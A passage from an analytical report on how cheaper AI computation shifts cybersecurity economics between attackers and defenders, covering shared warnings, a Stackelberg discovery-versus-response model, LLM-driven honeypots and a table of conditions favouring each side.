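where d is the amount of AI the defender has deployed. If R₀ is 0.46 and α + β is 0.2, the ratio reaches 1 when d is 2.7. From that point, the attacker's next unit has more effect than the defender's, even though the defender started with a clear advantage.

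### Who pays for shared defences

Heitzenrater argues in a RAND paper, *The Winning Economics of Cybersecurity in an Age of Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that AI can improve defenders' economics. Bono presents the model as a formal version of this argument, in which defenders gain only if warnings on one system help protect the others and attackers have trouble adapting to the defences.

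Organisations could save a lot by sharing what they learn about attacks. If 1,000 companies each spend $10,000 investigating the same new attack, they spend $10 million in total. If one company investigates it and tells the others, the total cost is $10,000 plus whatever the others spend acting on the warning. The attacker then has to find a new method to attack any of them.

But the company that investigates may get little of the benefit. Suppose that preparing a warning for others costs $5,000 and saves each of the 1,000 companies $100. The warning is worth $100,000 to the group but only $100 to the company that writes it, so that company has no financial reason to share. A company that strengthens only its own defences may also divert attackers to its neighbours. Bono concludes that organisations probably spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. The argument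 is informal, because the mathematical model has only one defender.

Cheaper inference could lower the $5,000 if a model wrote the warning and removed customers' private details. It would not settle who is liable if the warning is wrong, or make a company more willing to admit that someone broke in.

### When attacks are almost free

The models discussed so far treat defence as a single kind of investment. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* separates finding a flaw before an attacker does from repairing the damage after a break-in. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first, in this case the defender, who chooses how much to spend on each activity. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in.

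Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which it ends a break-in. The attacker gives up when

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside the system, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of a unit of search. If search becomes ten times cheaper, the defender has to raise m · μ tenfold to keep the attacker away. It could do this by making both discovery and response about 3.2 times as fast.

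That may cost more than the break-ins would. The paper calculates the cheapest combination of spending and losses for one set of example values, in which both rates start at 1.

| Cost of attack | Best discovery rate | Best response rate | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 58% |
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 73% |

As attacks get cheaper, the defender first spends more on both discovery and response and keeps the attacker away. When attacks become very cheap, the best plan is to put all additional money into response. The attacker is then searching so hard that a little more discovery rarely helps the defender find a flaw first, while faster response still shortens every break-in. At the lowest attack cost, a defender who can invest in response has total costs of 4.1, compared with 6.6 for one who can invest only in discovery.

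The paper's values do not come from real attacks, so the point at which spending should shift is unknown. The result also assumes that losses grow steadily with the length of a break-in. This is reasonable for an intruder who spends 76 days copying records, as at Equifax, but not for a theft from a smart contract, which can take all the money in a single transaction. In such cases, the defender still has to find the flaw first, however cheap attacks are.

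### Making attackers waste money

A defender can try to raise the attacker's costs instead of reducing its own. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with honeypots, which are fake systems that exist only to attract intruders. An agent that breaks into one may spend hours reading invented files and trying passwords that open nothing.

One proposal is to judge a honeypot by its "Deception Exchange Rate", the effort it makes attackers waste divided by the resources the defender spends. The proposal also calls for giving each intruder their own version of the fake system and keeping any files they plant there, because a returning attacker may notice if their earlier changes are gone.

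The researchers have so far measured only the defender's side. Their honeypot answers common commands with ordinary software and uses a language model for the rest. Together with shorter prompts and stored answers, this cut tokens per session by 63%, from about 13,100 to 4,900. At GPT-6 Luna's late-2026 prices, those 4,900 tokens would cost less than a quarter of a cent. Setting up and supervising the honeypot would cost much more.

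Making the deception convincing was harder. Some models wrote out their reasoning on the fake computer's screen, which would reveal the trick. One model gave plausible answers to about 97% of commands in isolated tests but only 57% in the working honeypot. After the researchers fixed this, it gave plausible answers to all 13 commands in a short test. They have not tested whether attackers who suspect a honeypot would recognise it. The separate version for each intruder is still only a design.

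The researchers describe an attacker's reason to continue as

expected gain = p · q · V − C

where p is the chance the attacker sees of reaching the target, q is how likely they think it is to be genuine and useful, V is its value to them, and C is the cost of continuing. Suppose an attacker sees a 10% chance of reaching data worth $200 and is 90% sure that it will be genuine. The data are worth $18 in expectation, so spending $6 to continue makes sense. If decoys lower the chance to 5% and the confidence to 50%, the expected value falls to $5 and the attacker should leave.

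If $5 of the $6 is inference and its price falls tenfold, continuing costs only $1.50 and is worthwhile again. The decoys would then have to reduce the attacker's confidence below 15% to make the attacker stop. Wasting an attacker's tokens becomes a weaker defence as tokens get cheaper, although doubt about whether stolen data are real still lowers their value.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect deception to work best against automated mass attacks, in which the attacker expects to gain little from each target. A government that wants a particular secret may be willing to spend almost any amount to get it. A honeypot can only delay such an attacker and reveal its methods.

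### Conditions for each side to gain

Cheap computation can change how useful an advantage is, even if the advantage doesn't come from prices. Lohn lists nine such advantages for each side. Defenders, for example, can observe their own networks, which helps them more when a model can read every log. Attackers benefit more from being able to choose whom to strike when a model can examine every possible target.

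The table lists the conditions from these models. Some can favour the attacker and others the defender for the same organisation, and a large gain in one row can outweigh losses in several others.

| What matters | Cheaper computation helps attackers if | Cheaper computation helps defenders if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Defenders still miss many of the flaws that attackers can find | Defenders find nearly all of them |
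| Repair | Half or more of the flaws that defenders find stay open | Defenders repair nearly everything they find |
| Quality of models | Attackers have a newer model that finds flaws older ones cannot | Defenders get the best model first, or affordable ones find nearly as much |
| Main expense | Attackers pay mostly for computation and defenders for staff | Models take over much of the defenders' work, or attackers still depend on scarce people such as money mules |
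| Number of systems | Organisations add systems and agents faster than they can watch them | Automated monitoring keeps up, and a warning on one system protects the others |
| Speed | Attackers speed up more than detection does | Detection speeds up more, or defenders can slow risky actions |
| Timing of the damage | The attacker can do all the damage at once | Damage builds up over time and defenders can respond quickly |
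| Attacker's motive | The target is worth almost any price | Profits are small enough for modest costs or doubts to remove them |
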